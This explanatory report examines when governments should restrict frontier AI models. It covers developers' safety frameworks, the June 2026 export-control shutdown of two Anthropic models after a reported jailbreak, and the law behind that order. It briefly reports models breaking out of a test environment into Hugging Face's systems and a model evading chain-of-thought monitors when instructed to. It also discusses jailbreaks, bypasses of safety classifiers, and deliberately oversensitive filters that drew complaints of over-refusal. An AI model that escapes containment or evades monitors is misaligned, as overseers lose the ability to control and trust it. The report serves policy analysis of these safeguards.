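# When governments should restrict frontier AI models that their developers judge safe enough

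## What do developers' safety frameworks decide, and what would a government restriction add?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models. Before releasing one, they have to assess whether someone could use it to do grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Each company makes this assessment under its own safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards those capabilities trigger, and who decides on release.

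A government restriction is a binding order, or a request backed by the threat of one, that delays, limits or ends access to a model. Few people object when the developer doubts that the model is safe enough. The hard case is when officials restrict a model that its developer has judged safe enough, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Developers' safety frameworks date back to September 2023, when Anthropic introduced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). In that version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Google DeepMind followed with the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. In *Common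 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation nonprofit METR later counted twelve developers with published policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies.

### From a dangerous capability to a threshold

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow from start to finish because the company publicly took its model GPT-6 Astra through it in August and September 2026.

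Developers first decide which capabilities to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. And it must either happen at once or have no feasible remedy. Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Political persuasion does not, and OpenAI handles it under other policies. A cyberattack costing one billion dollars would fall below the threshold for severe economic damage, so a government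 worried about one would have to look at OpenAI's other rules.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

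The company then tests the model. OpenAI's evaluators use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better technique. It runs automated tests first, then expert investigations where it wants more evidence.

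The process for Astra began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the later results. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on it, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attack chains against both. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

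The other two companies set their thresholds differently. The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "Critical Capability Levels", and the company sets an alert threshold for each so that it has warning before a model reaches that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. But it no longer specifies in advance which tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections must follow. Instead, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is under control.

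### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards usually leave a dangerous capability in the model but keep people, or the model acting on its own, from using it. OpenAI sorts its protections against malicious users by the claim each one supports: that users cannot get the capability because the model refuses, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Developers combine several protections. A plan Anthropic published in October 2024 had four layers: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower analysis afterwards, and a rapid response to any new way around the other layers. Protections against the model itself include training it to stay within its instructions, cutting it off from the internet, and running monitors that can stop a task midway.

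A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class. For example, presenting a request as homework might get a model to explain a flaw in one program but fail on the next program. With a universal jailbreak, anyone who copies the method gets help with most requests of that kind. When it explained a change to its policy in 2025, Anthropic wrote that its main worry about weapons was large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

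On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the percentage doesn't show whether the other 8.5% were isolated successes or came from one method that would work repeatedly. Even a universal jailbreak of the refusals would not necessarily defeat the other layers of protection, since the company may still detect the account and close it.

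### Residual risk and the decision to release

Someone has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. At OpenAI, staff write a report that matches each route to harm with the safeguards against it and estimates the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no figure for how low that risk must be. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the decision and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

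OpenAI first delayed parts of its work on Astra. That summer, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. The 2025 framework had left the safeguards for a Critical model to be written later and called for a halt to development until then. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI both described what those safeguards had to cover and judged that Astra's were sufficient.

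It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, discloses that when researchers instructed Astra to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, it sometimes could. The chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it acts, and many of OpenAI's monitors rely on it. The overview also reports that Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor when nobody was pushing it to misbehave. Under the framework, it was up to OpenAI to judge whether the second finding made up for the first.

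Anthropic asks more broadly whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It has to explain its answer in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Google DeepMind considers how well the mitigations work, how wide the release is and what other public models can already do. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which is true of all three developers.

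A developer uses its safety framework to decide whether it is willing to release its own model. The developer wrote the standard and can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

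Under a government restriction, someone who does not sell the model would make the decision, and the developer could not undo it by revising its safety framework. A restriction that covered every frontier developer could also address the competitive problem that Anthropic describes. An order against a single company's model cannot address that problem and may send customers to a less careful rival.

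### The forms a restriction can take

Restrictions run from a few weeks' wait to a model that nobody may run. The table goes roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Form | What the government does | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Requested delay | Asks for a later release, with an order in reserve | Use the model internally and prepare the launch |
| Staged access | Requires release to vetted users first and the public later | Serve the vetted group, then widen access |
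| Limits on classes of user | Bars some groups, for example by country or lack of verified identity | Serve everyone else |
| Licence before release | Forbids release until an authority approves | Test, improve and apply |
| Recall | Orders the withdrawal of a model already in use | Keep the model for internal work |
| Shutdown | Orders the developer to stop running the model altogether | Store it |

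Developers already impose the milder restrictions themselves. OpenAI delayed Astra and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), withheld its strongest cyber functions from general users. A small group of testers got those functions first, and a wider programme for defenders was to follow. When a government imposes the same arrangement, officials choose the first group and decide when the next stage begins.

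Under the first three forms, a developer can release a model unless officials intervene, whereas a licensing authority can block a release by failing to make a decision. A recall works only while the developer, or a company under its control, hosts the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download and run. The forms are only roughly in order of severity, since a three-day recall could cost a company less than waiting a year for a licence would.

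Of the six restrictions, only a shutdown applies to a model that is still inside the company. This gap in the other five matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a ban on public release would not have stopped it. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A government could make that documentation a condition of training and enforce it with a partial shutdown.

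Duties to publish or report differ from restrictions on release. They give officials information that may lead them to step in, but they do not by themselves stop a developer that has filed every report from releasing a model. OpenAI (2026) handles these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers reporting on models and on safety incidents. OpenAI issued it in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

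### Three kinds of disagreement

When a government and a developer fall out over a model, they may be disagreeing about any of three things.

- The facts of the model's risk: the developer thinks a jailbreak is narrow, and government testers think it is universal.
- How much risk is acceptable: both put the chance of a catastrophic attack at one in ten thousand a year, and only the developer thinks the benefits are worth it.
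- Who has the right to decide: both would prefer the model to wait a month, but the developer denies that a minister may order it to.

More testing can narrow the first disagreement, but it cannot settle the second, because two people with the same estimate of a risk can still disagree about whether to accept it. Testing has no bearing on the third. In practice the first two are hard to separate. "Sufficiently minimize" covers both how well safeguards work and how much danger is tolerable, and a company that uses the phrase need not say how much of its confidence comes from each. An official who responds with a new jailbreak may have shown that the developer got the facts wrong, or may only have found a risk that the developer knew about and accepted.

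Anthropic and OpenAI both support outside oversight that would apply to the whole industry, and both see a role for government in it. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate. National regulation is one form this could take, with auditors and standards bodies filling in for now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and for government measures to help pace the frontier. A company can sincerely support such a system and still contest a particular order by arguing that the official who signed it lacked the legal power, or the knowledge, to overrule the people who built the model.

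## What happened when the US government overruled a developer in June 2026?

Anthropic released two new models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer because of an order from the US Commerce Department. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. The controls lasted eighteen days. Officials and the company disagree about how serious the problem was, how much warning Anthropic had and whether it refused to act.

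### The release on 9 June

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing. The company had started that programme in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which could find flaws that human specialists had missed for decades and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic intended the firms behind critical software to use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, count 12 launch partners and about 40 US companies that joined later.

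Fable 5 was the version for the public. Its most important extra safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive, so they also flagged many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only low-risk material. Security professionals complained that the model refused too much.

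Anthropic warned at launch that some jailbreaks would probably get past its safeguards, because it doubted that any developer could prevent them all. It aimed to keep the jailbreaks that were easy to find narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and catch abuse through monitoring. To make the monitoring possible, it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

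The government knew that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times and nobody had objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release. No law required the company to seek approval. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished designing it.

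Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of its models. That spring the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials were therefore considering the measure they used on 12 June before anyone had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5.

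### From Amazon's report to the Commerce Department's letter

The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company and supplies much of its computing power. While stress-testing Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers told Anthropic what they had found.

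Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, the company's chief executive, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. According to the same sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. The two versions are compatible if officials asked for feedback and Jassy gave it on that call. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it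 did not name, also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The two sides' accounts of Friday 12 June are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day and could not persuade it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. The Atlantic's *This Is How America Loses the AI Race* also reports the 90-minute deadline and says the government imposed the controls when Anthropic did not comply.

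Cai and Haslett give the most detailed timetable. Senior officials, including Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, met on Friday morning to discuss the model, then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials claimed they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

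This timetable fits a call at 1 pm better than hours of talks early in the day, although officials may have spoken to other people at Anthropic before they reached Amodei. It leaves about four hours between the first call with him and the letter. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reprinted a senior White House official's later description of the controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". That could be a fair description of the afternoon. If the 90 minutes began at 1 pm, they ran out at 2:30, and the government waited nearly three more hours before it acted.

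During the calls, Amodei argued that Amazon had found a specific bypass, which did not carry the same risk as a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. He thought he was clearing up a misunderstanding, but Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which first reported the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

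Americans were still formally allowed to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. Allied countries lost access along with rivals. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

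David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and former White House "AI czar", published the fullest version of the government's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration, and wrote that the restriction could end as soon as the company had repaired the flaw.

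Anthropic had published its account on Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the bypass revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

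| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | Grave, because it opened up a "cyber weapon" | Narrow, with a few minor and already known flaws as the result |
| Other models | None posed the same threat, because none matched Mythos | Several public models could find the same flaws without a bypass |
| The evidence | The NSA had seen Amazon's findings, and the details were secret | Officials offered only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no specifics |
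| The request on Friday | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and went ahead anyway | The government had approved the release |

Some of these statements are compatible. The official who told Axios that no other model reached the bar set by Mythos was comparing the most that each model could do. Anthropic was comparing what the bypass had actually produced with what people could get elsewhere. Mythos can be far better at hacking than GPT-5.5 even if GPT-5.5 would have freely produced everything that this bypass yielded. The two sides also agree that Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, but they disagree about whether that made the release reckless.

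The accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused to resolve the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. Anthropic left both models running until the letter came, and it acknowledges that Amodei disputed the government's view of the risk. An official who wanted the model down that afternoon could easily have taken this for a refusal, even if Amodei was offering to work on a repair.

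Most outside specialists who commented sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report on the bypass and told The Atlantic that Fable had been doing ordinary defensive work, as its makers intended. Anthropic gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor thought the bypass had not brought out the abilities that made Mythos famous. Other experts wrote an open letter to the administration pointing out that rival models had the same weakness. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak "was very serious" and that the specifics were classified, so these specialists could not take them into account.

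Some of the secret material may have concerned China. The news site Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access. Nolan summarized the report as saying the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware summarized it as saying the group had got into Mythos. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Evidence of such access would have been a much stronger reason for a sudden shutdown than a handful of known flaws. If officials had it, it is hard to see why they would not have mentioned it to the company they wanted to persuade, unless they feared exposing how they knew.

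On the first night, an official gave Axios another reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. This reason has little to do with Amazon's bypass, since Anthropic could not make federal agencies patch their networks faster by repairing a classifier. By that reasoning, the order might have applied even to a Fable 5 with no known jailbreak.

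### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place, an outcome Herrera and Nolan describe as an impasse. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The government eventually settled for less. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers had come to show that they had already dealt with the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged their changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

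The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. This sequence followed from the government's worry that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might give strangers Mythos's capabilities. The organisations with Mythos 5 already had those capabilities, and officials knew who they were. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations on 9 July, when Quartz (2026) reported on OpenAI's latest release.

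Anthropic published the results of its investigation on the day the controls ended. It had given the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration. These were the three models above, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku is the company's small, cheap model, so the exploit cannot have been difficult.

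The retest is good evidence that the material in Amazon's report was harmless, or at least that people could still get it after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and did not publish how many attempts each model needed. But it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have contradicted it, and Moussouris and Stamos had reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier. The retest does not rule out that the same bypass would have worked on harder targets, which the weaker models could not have handled.

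To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour that Amazon had reported. It now blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, Anthropic writes, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms, so Fable 5 now hands over more harmless requests to Opus 4.8 during routine coding and debugging than it did at launch. Programmers bear this inconvenience even though, on Anthropic's own evidence, weaker models could also produce everything the technique produced in Amazon's report.

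According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Techopedia says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, and with the official's statement to Axios that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Perhaps the testers thought the system was strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. We know their opinion only through Anthropic and an unnamed official, who each had a reason to report only the part that favored their side.

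Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any later model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for the testing. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which officials and developers did not have on 12 June.

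### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's models were offline. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model released first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came from talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, Stan (2026) wrote that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

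This was formally a request, but Techopedia says Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Twelve days after the letter to Anthropic, Altman would have known what might follow if OpenAI ignored him.

OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June, with roughly 20 customers. It objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It had gone along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a statement that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new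 AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

In this case nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak. OpenAI judged that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing only about a third as much output. This capability may explain the request better than any concern about Sol's safeguards. In mid-June an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, and Sol was the first model from another company to come close.

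The restriction ended more smoothly than Anthropic's had. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve, in what Altman described to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth". The Commerce Department then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview. OpenAI had lost about two weeks but never had to withdraw a model that people were using. The news site The Decoder (2026) noted at the time that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models, so no one could tell from the approval what the next model would have to pass.

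At least some officials still saw export controls as an option. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told the news site The Information that they could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### What each side could show on 12 June

When Lutnick sent his letter, the government had Amazon's report and the NSA's reading of it, and had heard from at least five other companies. It could also point to Anthropic's own warning that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) quoted that warning the next morning. If only the safeguards prevented serious damage, evidence that somebody had got past them deserved an urgent response. But officials had not shown Anthropic or the public a universal jailbreak,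 or any harm from a narrow one. Nor had they explained why an exploit that other models could also produce justified withdrawing only Anthropic's.

Anthropic could show that it, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It had also checked that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. This was a strong answer to the report, but it did not address any concerns officials had not shared. Anthropic also had only an afternoon to make its case to people who had reason to distrust it.

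Several important facts came out later. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which it disclosed on 30 June along with the retest by model. The exploit turned out to be trivial, but leaving it out of the first statement made the finding sound less serious than it was. In July a US official told Axios that Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction. Amodei had rung Lutnick back on the night of the letter after realising that he would have to take the models offline altogether. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The ban on foreigners was therefore a way to get a complete shutdown.

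The same official said that the government had run its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The official did not tell Axios when the tests took place or what they found, so it is unclear whether anyone in government had tried the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

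## What powers do governments have to restrict a model?

Congress has never passed a law that lets an official block an AI model for being too dangerous. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline using export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. No court has decided whether that law allows this. The European Union has a legal power written specifically to restrict dangerous models, China screens AI services before the public can use them, and Britain depends on developers' cooperation.

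### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it this authority, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether they need a licence.

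An "is informed" letter is quicker. BIS writes privately to one company, telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Those letters concerned particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

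Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

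The second provision fits the order badly. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would interest a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that BIS had a factual basis for this concern. But under the letter, a British hospital needed the same licence as a Russian spy agency. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

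The first provision looks like the better of the two because it has no list of countries and the Act gives a letter of this type as an example of an interim control. But it covers only exports and transfers, so the department also had to show that Anthropic was exporting or transferring something.

### Does answering a foreigner's prompt export anything?

The letter relied on two meanings of "export". The first is sending an item out of the United States. The second, called a "deemed export", is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. If an American firm shows an Indian engineer in Texas the design of a controlled chip, the law treats that as an export to India.

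Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, certain dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

Giving a foreigner the model's weights, which are its parameters, is the clearest case of an export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it could have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw. The department seems to have recognised the problem, because when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back to selected partners on 26 June, he also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model.

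The department had to treat use of the model as an export in order to restrict ordinary customers' access. The Harvard Law Review essay argues against this. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the same view of cloud computing: using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, and companies had relied on them for years.

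In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown's lawyers take this as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill's passage supports their reading but does not settle it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

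The department's best reply is that selling access to a model gradually transfers the technology if a rival can use the model's answers to reproduce its abilities. In this process, called distillation, the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An engineer can work back from object code to source code with a lot of effort, yet the regulations expressly leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible. This argument is strong for foreigners inside the United States but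 weaker for users abroad, because sending a program out of the country can be an export even in object code. For those users, the better argument is that Anthropic sends them answers and keeps the model.

The remaining theory applies the controls to the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some could count as "technology," which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, including some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working attack on a bank's network might qualify, for example, and the model plainly releases it to whoever reads the answer. The department would then not have to show that access to a model is a release of the model.

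But the letter required a licence for the two models by name. It did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build. The theory is also too narrow to support a complete ban, since a foreigner who asks Fable 5 for a soup recipe gets no controlled information. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how much Amazon's bypass had opened up, which is the main fact in dispute.

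Rozenshtein called the authority for the order "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, whose author had read the letter, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The second assessment looks right, because the output theory was the government's best argument for applying the order to ordinary users, and Lutnick's letter did not use it.

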